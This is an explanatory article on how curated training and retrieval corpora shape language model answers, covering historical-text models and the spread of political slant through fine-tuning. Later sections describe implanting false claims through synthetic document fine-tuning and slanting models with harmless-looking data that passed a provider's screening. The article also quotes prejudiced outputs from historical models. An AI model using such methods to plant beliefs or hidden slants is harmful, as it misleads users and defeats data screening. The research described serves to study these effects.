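# How curated training and retrieval corpora shape the answers of AI models, and how those answers are tested

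## What is a curated corpus, and how does it reach a model's answers?

A corpus is a body of texts that people or programs search, count or learn from. In a curated corpus, somebody has chosen or filtered the texts, whether by source, date, subject, quality or viewpoint. Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on one corpus, and many finished products also look up passages in another while composing an answer. Whoever selects the texts therefore has some influence on the answers, and how much depends largely on whether the model is trained on the texts or looks them up.

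Linguists used the word "corpus" before AI researchers did, and they used it more strictly. Sinclair (2004), in *Corpus and Text*, reserved it for electronic text that a designer selects to represent a language or a variety of one. The usual selection criteria he lists include the type of text, its domain, its place of origin and its date. On that definition, the World Wide Web is not a corpus, because nobody designed it and its dimensions are unknown. AI researchers apply the word to any body of text that a model trains on or searches.

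Sinclair also denied that a language has "correct proportions" for a corpus to copy. Builders have to sample, and decisions that look harmless at the time later affect the results. In his example, a sponsor of the collection that became the Bank of English asked around 1980 for plenty of "good writing", so the designers included a lot of contemporary fiction. When a team later used the collection to write a learners' grammar, verbs such as *wail*, *bark* and *grin* came out far too prominent as ways of introducing speech. The team could roughly correct for this only because the designers had recorded what they included and why.

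A rule for selecting text can shift the contents of a corpus even when the rule doesn't mention them. For *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) selected training text by its licence to lower the risk of copyright claims. The public-domain part of their corpus was 86% legal text and less than 1% news.

Software does most of the selecting for web-scale corpora. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual starting point, a mixture that developers weight towards sources they regard as good, such as Wikipedia and books. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented the rest of the process for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They filtered and weighted 252.6 billion web documents in several steps, none of which checked whether a page was true. Rules against spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages and languages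 other than English cut the documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small program then scored each page's quality by how much it resembled a few collections of explanatory answers and chat conversations that the team had picked as good examples, in contrast to a sample of general web text. One illustration of the method discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. To set the balance of subjects, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and favoured the mixture with the best predicted test results. This raised the share of science and software, but a different set of tests produced a different mixture.

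Outsiders can rarely inspect such choices. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists its roughly 27 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) by dataset, including a deliberately increased share of German. It contrasts this breakdown with the common practice of publishing only a total.

Curators can openly select texts for their viewpoint. Researchers led by Sherief Reda and Ahmed Agiza gathered posts from Truth Social, a platform popular among American conservatives, to make one set of models lean right, and posts from the more liberal political forums of Reddit to make another set lean left (Brown University, *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies*).

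Most curation falls somewhere between filtering spam and assembling a partisan collection. Suppose, for example, that an enthusiast has built an archive of 1,000 one-paragraph passages on a disputed herbal remedy for joint pain. Of these, 800 favour the remedy and 200 report doubts or failures. The archive is therefore 80% favourable, which might match the medical evidence or might reflect which newsletters the enthusiast happened to subscribe to.

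### Next-text prediction

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them, and training consists of adjusting the weights whenever the model makes an error, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The basic exercise is to predict the next token. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and the training program then changes the weights slightly so that the token that did follow becomes more probable. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, give the quantity that training tries to make small:

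$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the correct token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

Suppose many passages in the remedy archive contain the words "patients who took it felt", followed by "better" in 80% of them and "unchanged" in the other 20%. A model that gives "better" a probability of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.69. At 0.99 the average penalty rises to 0.93, because the penalty is so large when the next word is "unchanged". The average is lowest, at 0.50, when the probability is exactly 0.8. The model therefore minimizes its penalty by matching the proportions in the corpus, whatever the patients really felt. The review *Hallucination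 to Truth* (2025) makes the general point that models absorb inaccurate and fictional statements in training with no explicit mechanism for telling them from true ones.

### Routes through the weights

Texts can shape a model's answers through pretraining, continued pretraining, fine-tuning or retrieval. The first three change the model's weights. Retrieval changes only the context, which is the text the model is given when it answers.

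Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage, in which the model predicts each token of a very large corpus in turn. The Olmo 3 corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this stage and the two shorter ones that follow it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. At 200 tokens a passage, the remedy archive would make up about one part in 30 million of such a corpus. It would be a tiny share of what the model processes about a remedy as widely discussed as aspirin, but it could be most of what the model ever processes about an obscure one.

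In continued pretraining, someone trains a finished model on new documents using the same prediction exercise. Developers do something similar on a large scale before they release a model, and call it midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) places it between pretraining and fine-tuning in both order and size. Olmo 3 had 100 billion tokens of midtraining, while a model from Apple had a trillion, according to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). Outside users work with far less. Yang and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia's accounts of American events in 2024, repeating them 20 times. If the remedy archive replaced those accounts, the enthusiast's 1,000 passages would be all of the new material instead of a tiny part of it, and what the model then wrote about the remedy would tend to move towards the archive's four-to-one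 balance.

Fine-tuning is usually shorter and uses example questions with good answers to adapt the model to a task or manner. Developers' fine-tuning can still be large. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts this final phase at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, including training by trial and reward. Users can fine-tune a model with far less. Reda told Brown University that about a day on a laptop was enough to override a model's even-handed manner. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the existing weights and trains a small add-on beside them, which reduces the number of adjustable values by a factor of 100 to 1,000, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

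The remedy archive contains no questions, so someone would have to write them, which adds a second round of selection. An editor who writes one answer from each passage gives the model 800 favourable examples and 200 unfavourable ones, while an editor who writes every answer to reflect the majority verdict gives it 1,000 favourable examples.

A developer who kept the earlier weights can easily go back to them, but loses everything the later training added. Removing particular texts is much harder, because no weight belongs to any one text. The clean method is to train again from the beginning without them, which for a large model means repeating weeks of work. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, add that even perfect removal may not get rid of a pattern, because the retrained model will still show it if the remaining texts teach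 it. Removing 50 favourable passages from the remedy archive, for example, still leaves 750.

Researchers have proposed many methods called "machine unlearning" that take less computation than retraining. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that the name fits only when the resulting model is practically indistinguishable from one retrained without the texts, and that much published work never includes this comparison. Many methods only suppress an output, and a paraphrase, a question in another language or a little further training can often bring the supposedly forgotten material back.

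Add-ons make it easier to remove documents from a model, provided the developer planned for removal. In *AdapterSwap* (2024), each add-on trains on its own share of the documents, so deleting a document means retraining only one add-on, which takes up to an eightieth of the computation of fine-tuning on everything again. After deletion, Llama 2 became much worse at completing the deleted documents, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 1.8 to 11.9. *FlexOlmo* (2025) extends the idea to larger components, each trained on a separate dataset, which an operator can switch off without retraining. Neither design helps remove text that was already part of an ordinary model's pretraining data.

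### The route through the context

Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), works more like an open-book examination. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Before any question arrives, software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, a retriever ranks the passages by relevance. The software then puts the top-ranked passages into the model's context with the question, and the model generates its answer from both. The designer fixes this sequence in advance in older systems, while in newer "agentic" ones the model decides for each question whether to search, what to search for and how often.

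The store can be any size, but little of it reaches a given answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passages of 128 to 256 tokens for questions about precise facts and 512 to 1,024 for summaries. Yang and colleagues' system retrieved 20 passages of up to 1,000 tokens, ranked them again and passed four to the model. A model using the remedy archive might likewise receive only four of its 1,000 passages. If a passage's verdict did not affect its ranking, all four would be favourable about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and in those cases the 200 dissenting passages would have no effect on the answer.

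To remove a passage, an operator simply deletes it from the store, and no later search can find it. Min and colleagues designed their SILO model around this property. They trained its weights on text with permissive licences and kept riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, in a searchable store from which the text's owners could withdraw it. If the same or similar text was also used in pretraining, deleting it from the store does not remove its influence on the weights.

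The same texts can have very different effects depending on how they reach the model. Yang and colleagues tested this with four-option questions about the events of 2024, on small models trained before that year. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights got 27.8% right before the researchers added anything, where guessing would give 25%. Continued pretraining on the articles raised the score to 32.9%, retrieval to 67.2% and fine-tuning to 83.2%. The last score overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, since the practice and test questions came from the same passages and had the same format. The continued pretraining was also light, using a LoRA add-on. The result is decent evidence that training a model on documents does not guarantee that their contents will appear in its answers, but weaker evidence of how the routes would rank in today's much larger models.

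### Faithfulness, factual accuracy and representativeness

Suppose somebody asks a system that searches the remedy archive whether the remedy works. The retriever supplies four favourable passages, and the system answers, "Yes, it relieves joint pain." Suppose also that large trials outside the archive found that the remedy gave no more relief than a placebo, and that only three in ten joint specialists think it works.

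An answer is faithful if the sources given to the model support it. All four passages contain the claim, so the answer is faithful. An answer that reported the passages as unfavourable would be unfaithful. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 but the summary states that the regulator rejected it. The test needs a definite set of sources, so it suits retrieval well but is hard to apply to an answer from stored knowledge, where nobody can identify the passages behind it.

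An answer is factually accurate if it is true, whatever its sources contain. Given the trials, this answer is false. If the model had instead ignored the four passages and answered from its training that the remedy does no better than a placebo, its answer would have been accurate but unfaithful. Much of the literature calls both inaccuracy and unfaithfulness "hallucination", and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* notes that papers differ in how they separate the kinds.

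Representativeness is how well answers reflect the range of views in a stated population or body of expert opinion. The answer fails here as well, because it presents the view of three specialists in ten and leaves out the other seven. That judgement depends on the population, however, since a large majority of the authors in the archive hold favourable views. Sinclair met the same difficulty in building corpora. By some accounts, the tabloid *The Sun* was the document an ordinary English citizen was most likely to look at, and he asked whether a corpus of British English should then contain more of it than of anything else. The answer depends on whether one counts readers or publications, so a claim that a corpus or a model is representative has no definite meaning until someone specifies the population and how to count it.

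## What does a model learn from training on a chosen body of text?

Models trained from scratch on old texts offer the clearest evidence, because almost everything they produce has to come from the chosen corpus. An ordinary chatbot has already been trained on so much of the web that it is hard to tell what an added collection contributed. Historians also want models trained only on old texts because they lack hindsight. A model whose corpus ends in 1913, for example, has not learned about the First World War. According to *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, a model trained on modern text cannot forget what happened later, and no prompt fully removes its hindsight.

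Göttlich and colleagues in Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights, 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. The largest model of this kind in the spring of 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because later works are still under copyright in the United States. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and 54 billion tokens of training text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of those tokens come from books in Harvard's library, so what the model learned about the past depends largely on what one American university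 collected.

### General ability

Talkie and TypewriterLM write coherent English, but they do much worse than recent models on standard tests. Luo and colleagues compared them on ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard part, and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Random guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Weights | Text up to | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
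|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

The talkie model needs about eight times as many weights as GPT-2 XL to reach a similar HellaSwag score. Some of this gap comes from the test's modern English. Luo and colleagues picked HellaSwag items about fairly timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had an AI model rewrite 2,048 of them in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Qwen still led by 14 points, so unfamiliar language accounts for only part of the difference.

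For a more controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on web pages. The twin did better on average, though the two were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The developers suspect that much of the rest comes from the subjects the old texts cover and from bad transcription. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same computation on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

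A model can apply some of what it learns to subjects its corpus never mentions. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. The models rarely succeeded, and only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one success, a model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a function that encodes messages into one that decodes them.

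### Measuring what a model knows of the past

Luo and colleagues built a test called HISTORY-EVENT from 2,344 events in Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. The events date from 1700 to 2025, so each historical model should show familiarity with the earlier ones but not the later ones. The researchers measure this by the probability a model gives to a description of the event and by its answer to a direct question.

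The first measurement is called surprise. The program presents a sentence that describes an event and gives its year, and records the probability the model assigned to each token. Surprise is then measured in bits per byte (BPB):

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\text{negative log-likelihood}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes}}$$

The negative log-likelihood is the same sum of log probabilities used as the training loss. It is measured in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. Dividing also by the text's length in bytes, which for plain English is the number of characters, allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different tokens. If a description of 100 bytes has a negative log-likelihood of 69.3 nats, its surprise is 69.3 / (0.693 × 100), or 1.0 bit per byte. A model would get the same score by giving every character a probability of one half.

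TypewriterLM averages 1.24 bits per byte on events up to its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. The difference compounds over a sentence. At those averages, a 100-byte description of a later event is roughly 70 billion times less probable than one of an earlier event. The talkie base model, before any chat training, rises from 1.14 to about 1.6. Llama 3.1, a modern model, has nearly flat scores across the decades and does slightly better on recent events, so the rise in the historical models is unlikely to come only from the way Wikipedia describes recent events.

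Surprise is still an indirect measure of knowledge, because it also depends on wording. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. The largest model's surprise at the Polish for "second world war" was only 0.73 bits per byte, because each word was ordinary in 1900, compared with 8.17 for NKWD, the Polish initials of the Soviet secret police. The same model could complete sentences about later events fluently by moving them into the period of its training text. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

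Surprise also does not jump at the cutoff date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on 12,262 classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840, and tested it on court histories compiled later. Relative to a modern model's, its surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. But this relative surprise had been rising since the late eighteenth century, and the official court chronicles in the corpus stop at 1820. When Liu added later court records to the corpus of a smaller model, the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.16. The measure therefore reflects how thoroughly the corpus covers a given year, and the nominal cutoff is a poor guide to the model's knowledge of the thinly covered years just before it.

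The second half of HISTORY-EVENT tests whether a model can say what an event was and when it happened. Luo and colleagues used a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to pick the questions and mark the answers. They kept the 1,744 questions that Gemini answered correctly, which favours events that are still famous. Under the strict standard, an answer has to give the right year and at least one correct detail that was not in the question. For events before their cutoffs, the chat version of talkie passed 34.5% of the time and the better version of TypewriterLM 6.2%. Under a looser standard that ignores the year, they passed 53.3% and about 20% of the time. These scores are low, given that books and newspapers of the time must have covered most of the events.

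How a model is questioned also greatly affects how much it appears to know. Before chat training, talkie passed only 2.9% of the strict questions. The chat training probably did more to make existing knowledge available than to add knowledge, although some practice conversations with a modern model may also have supplied facts. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse on a different kind of test, which checked which of several possible answers a model gave the highest probability. On questions of knowledge and inference, the talkie base model chose correctly 44.0% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the chat version. A single figure for how much a model "knows" can therefore mislead, since the same training may help it explain an event but make it worse at ranking candidate answers.

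### Text from after the cutoff

A version of talkie answered "Franklin Roosevelt" when asked who was president of the United States in 1936. It also listed three laws from his New Deal, but misdated two of them. The finished model also produces some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The developers had filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but the filter missed some. Modern books catalogued with the wrong date can slip into such a corpus, as can old books with a modern introduction or footnotes.

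Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their likely sources. Library records often date a periodical by the year it began, so every later volume of an old series can pass a filter based on that date. TypewriterLM's knowledge that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 probably came from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Such leaks were rare in the test results, where at most 0.1% of answers about events after the cutoff passed the strict standard and at most 0.9% passed the looser one. But a model that recalls few events from before its cutoff would also fail to recall most of what leaked, so these rates put only a loose limit on the amount of late text in the corpus.

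Liu's first attempt at the Chinese model went wrong more seriously. Old Chinese books in open collections have no publication dates, so Liu initially dated each one by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program read the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, as the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The corpus was meant to end in 1840, but it consisted mostly of text from before 1644, with twentieth-century material scattered through it. When given a list of emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840, the model trained on this corpus predicted the start of the next reign's name. Liu then re-dated and cleaned the books, and the new model no longer continued the list correctly. But an audit of the new corpus found at least four whole books from after 1840 and a number of late prefaces and notes, none of which showed up in the tests of the model. A model can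 pass every test of its cutoff and still have trained on later text, so finding out what a corpus contains requires examining the corpus itself.

Chat training can also introduce modern influences into a model trained on old text. A base model only continues text, and most ready-made examples for teaching it to converse come from modern people or modern AI models. Levine and colleagues avoided these at first by making question-and-answer pairs out of etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they had Claude, a modern model, grade talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones with higher grades. The average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, a smaller version wrote in the style of online list articles, and the developers accept that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true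 to its period.

Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, accepting an example answer only if its words appeared in a passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". A modern model could write the question but could not bring its own vocabulary into the answer. They compared the resulting model, TypewriterLM, with GPT-1900, another historical model, whose developer used answers that modern AI wrote without this restriction. An AI judge preferred TypewriterLM in 46.5% of the comparisons, so the restriction seems to have reduced quality only slightly, at least by the modest standards of historical models.

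### Style

The choice of corpus most obviously affects a model's style. Underwood and colleagues drew 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies the kind of writer to imitate, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. In one type, the model fills a gap in a passage, and the wrong options are either false or too modern in style. The talkie base model gave the original wording the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. The two models share a design and a training budget, so the difference must come from the training text. Their scores on knowledge and inference were closer, at 44.0% and 34.1%.

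Kocur measured style by counting spellings. Before a 1918 spelling reform, many Polish words that now end in *-cja* could also end in *-cya*, and the corpus contains both forms. In passages held back from training, 33% of the relevant words had the modern form, compared with 27% in text written by Kocur's largest model. The modern Polish model Bielik used the modern form 96% of the time. Labelling the text as coming from a 1905 newspaper, in the spelling of the day, made no difference (97%). Four real passages in the old spelling brought Bielik's share down to 45% and the historical model's down to 3%. In this test, training on the style worked far better than giving examples of it, and describing it had almost no effect.

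A model can assign high probability to period prose and still write unconvincing answers. When Underwood and colleagues let models answer freely, commercial models did better than historical ones. The commercial models are better at following instructions and reasoning, which apparently outweighed their lack of period-specific training. No model they tested was fully persuasive.

### Attitudes

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared the moral views expressed by talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers turned survey questions into unfinished sentences about subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and married women taking paid work, which each model completed with a verdict and a reason. The models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve sentences. For example, talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful,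 because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

The ten-to-two split exaggerates how different the models are in general. The researchers looked for contested moral questions and based some of them on the survey items where public opinion had moved most. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to choose a side, because it had declined to in nearly a third of its initial answers. In repeated trials, talkie gave conflicting verdicts on euthanasia and on spanking children. The experiment still shows that talkie expresses attitudes that GPT-5.5 does not, and the old text is the obvious source.

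It is much less clear whose attitudes these are. For eight of the sentences, Yakura and colleagues could compare talkie with the oldest available Gallup poll on the same question. Talkie agreed with the majority on five, one more than expected by chance. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some disagreement may reflect real changes in opinion after the model's cutoff. There is also good reason to expect a mismatch because most people in 1930 never published anything. Göttlich and colleagues report that one speaker at their workshop argued that historical models inherit the gaps in what archives kept and what libraries later digitised. Yakura and colleagues describe talkie as an extension of the surviving written record and caution against treating it as a sample of the people of 1930.

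Kocur's Polish models absorbed the antisemitism of their sources. Prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a mid-sized model continued with the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest wrote in the tone of a population report and made up statistics that contradicted one another. That phrase is leading, so Kocur also used 2,577 neutral openings. About 12% of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group, and Kocur judged three of the 32 mentions he read to be prejudiced. The sample is too small for a reliable rate, but it suggests that an attitude can be present in a model without appearing in most of its output, and that a tester who never raises the subject could easily miss it.

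### Adding facts to a finished model

Few people can train a model from scratch. It is far more common to train a finished model further on a chosen corpus, in which case its earlier training still affects its answers. The model nevertheless picks up the style of the new text easily. Underwood and colleagues tested a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5, a modern model with 7 billion weights. It scored 36.2% on the gap-filling questions, up from 8.6% for the original and almost as high as talkie. Its score on questions of knowledge and inference fell slightly, from 37.0% to 34.4%.

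In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2024) directly studied how a model learns new facts. They asked Google's PaLM 2 model many factual questions, repeating each one many times, and sorted the facts by how often it got them right. Then they fine-tuned it on sets of questions and answers with different proportions of facts it had never got right. The model learned these new facts much more slowly than facts it had already got right. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions it had previously answered correctly, and these mistakes increased roughly in line with the number of new facts learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, mainly because the model had not yet learned the new facts.

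One interpretation is that such examples train a model to answer confidently from something other than its existing knowledge. The result comes from an older model fine-tuned on bare questions and answers, so it does not show that further training is generally a bad way to add knowledge.

A model's ability to use a new fact also depends on how many different wordings of it appear in the training text. Next-token prediction helps explain why. Training on the sentence "The 1911 trial enrolled forty patients" makes a model better at predicting "forty" after "The 1911 trial enrolled". It doesn't directly improve the model's prediction when somebody asks how large the earliest study was, because the question uses different words. Many different sentences about the same trial train the model to predict the fact after many different wordings.

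Zitong Yang, Neil Band and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*. They began with 265 articles and short books containing about 1.3 million tokens, a tiny corpus for pretraining. Another model listed the people, places and ideas in each document, then wrote new passages about how they were connected, producing 455 million tokens. The team trained Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, on this expanded corpus and tested it with multiple-choice questions about the documents, which it could not consult during the test. Its score rose from about 39% to 56%. Training on the original documents alone did not help, and simple paraphrases helped much less than the passages about connections. The score kept improving as the synthetic corpus grew, though each further gain required several times more text.

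This method also gives whoever runs it a second chance to shape the corpus, because the model that writes the new passages determines what they connect and emphasise. Any mistake it makes may be repeated in hundreds of variations. The same technique can implant a false claim. A developer has one model write thousands of news stories, textbook pages and forum posts in which the claim is true, then trains another model on them. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning.

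In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model treats an implanted claim the way it treats facts from its original training. They checked whether the claim influenced answers to related problems, such as a rough numerical estimate several steps removed from it. They also challenged the model and told it to examine its answer critically, to see if it would back down. Finally, they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to find out whether the claim was represented more like a true statement or a false one. Putting the claim in the prompt, or editing a few weights directly, produced only shallow acceptance. Training on synthetic documents often worked much better, and many of the claims implanted this way behaved like ordinary knowledge on all of these checks.

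The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world. Models could learn to repeat these claims but stopped repeating them more readily under pressure, and the probes could still distinguish them from real facts. This may be because a new claim has to fit with everything else the model has learned. A false law of physics conflicts with far more of a model's earlier training than a false detail about an obscure subject does.

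The herbal remedy archive would do well by this standard, since few models have much stored knowledge about an obscure remedy. Further training on its 1,000 passages would quickly teach a model their vocabulary and tone, and probably their favourable attitude, because 800 of them express it in some form. The size and date of a trial mentioned in only one passage would be much harder to retrieve from the model. If the enthusiast then had another model write several hundred new passages about that trial and added them to the training, those details would probably become retrievable too, whether or not the trial took place.

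## How far does a slant spread beyond the subject of the training texts?

A model trained on favourable passages about one herbal remedy might also become more favourable to other remedies, or to alternative medicine in general. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of spread with political text. In several experiments, they trained a model on one-sided answers about a single subject, such as economics, and its answers about crime or the environment moved towards the same side. Other experiments produced shifts with no consistent political direction. The results differ mostly because the researchers compared different things.

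Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further pretrained two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They then tested the models with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic and a social score, each from -10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but most shifts were small. One exception was RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to -3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Longer training on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

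The slant also affected tasks that don't involve stating an opinion. When Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the left-leaning versions were better at spotting hatred of black and gay people, while the right-leaning versions were better at spotting hatred of white people. These differences were at most about two percentage points.

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger effect with fine-tuning. The researchers had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six subjects. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on about 1,000 answers from one side on one subject, after removing questions that touched on the other five. Training on right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 strongly right-leaning on science. For Llama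 2, 100 answers about gender were enough to shift its views on the economy and race, and 1,000 still had a substantial effect when mixed with about 50 times as many ordinary examples. Scores on the Political Compass Test also moved in the trained direction. The main test probably exaggerates the shift a user would notice, because its prompt asked for an answer with "a distinct political ideology".

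### Two hundred answers about economics

Few companies would knowingly train a model on openly partisan answers, so Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested sets of 50 to 200 examples that look harmless. For the main experiment, they wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses that taxing capital discourages investment, and the left-leaning one stresses that the richest people hold much of the capital. The answers are in dry academic prose, make defensible claims and mention no parties or politicians. All the sets passed OpenAI's automatic screening of training data. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

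They call the spread of a slant to other subjects "ideological generalisation" and measure its breadth and its amplification. Breadth is the range of untrained subjects on which the model's answers shift. A judge, also GPT-4.1, scores each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For a question $q$, the shift is

$$\text{shift}(q) = \bar{s}_{\text{tuned}}(q) - \bar{s}_{\text{original}}(q)$$

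The two terms on the right-hand side are the average scores of the fine-tuned model and the original model over several answers to the same question. If the original averages 0.60 on a question about prisons and the fine-tuned model averages 0.35, the shift is -0.25, a move to the political right. The researchers average these shifts within each subject and count a subject as shifted if its average differs significantly from zero. Amplification is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than a few training examples in its prompt do.

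Outside economics, the average shift was -0.186 after training on the right-leaning answers and +0.168 after training on the left-leaning ones. Answers on all ten ideological subjects, including medicine, education and history before 1900, shifted significantly in the expected direction. The largest shift was -0.32, on criminal justice, after training on the right-leaning set. Answers about everyday matters such as shopping and food also shifted, mostly by less. Answers to questions with no obvious political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, shifted by 0.05 at most.

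The choice of judge made little difference. Three other AI judges agreed with GPT-4.1 on the direction of at least 97% of the significant shifts. The effect also appeared when the team used no judge and instead made each model choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

The team got a similar result with 100 short answers about music, which has less obvious links to politics than economics does. A model trained to prefer country music to hip-hop moved right on all ten ideological subjects, by about 0.22 on average, and one trained to prefer hip-hop moved left. Text written by people had a smaller effect. Training on published questions and answers from conservative and progressive think tanks produced average shifts of -0.07 and +0.11 respectively, even though much of that text is openly about policy.

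### Balanced answers and a second model

Training on the balanced economics answers also moved the model to the right. The table compares the three sets on four measures, including a repeat of the experiment on Gemma-3, an open model from Google with 12 billion weights.

| Economics answers | GPT-4.1: shift on ten subjects | GPT-4.1: left-leaning choices | GPT-4.1: Political Compass, economic | Gemma-3: average shift |
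|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70% | -8.38 | – |
| Right-leaning | -0.20 | 42% | -4.00 | -0.039 |
| Balanced | -0.05 | 59% | -3.50 | -0.060 |
| Left-leaning | +0.20 | 86% | -10.00 | +0.087 |

On the ten subjects, the balanced set moved GPT-4.1 a quarter as far as the right-leaning set did. On the Political Compass Test, and on Gemma-3's average, the balanced set moved the model slightly further than the right-leaning set did. Graham and colleagues suggest that the implications of balanced economics are still to the right of the original model's views.

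It is also possible that the training only removed part of the lean each model started with. Both original models averaged about 0.58, somewhat left of the neutral 0.5. Gemma-3 fell to 0.521 after balanced training and 0.543 after right-leaning training, so it stayed left of neutral. GPT-4.1 fell to about 0.38 after right-leaning training, clearly right of neutral.

A shift away from the original model therefore reflects both the slant and the effect of training on any economics text in that style. Comparing models trained on opposite answers to the same questions removes most of the second effect. By that comparison, the slant spread in both models, with a gap of about 0.40 in GPT-4.1 and 0.13 in Gemma-3.

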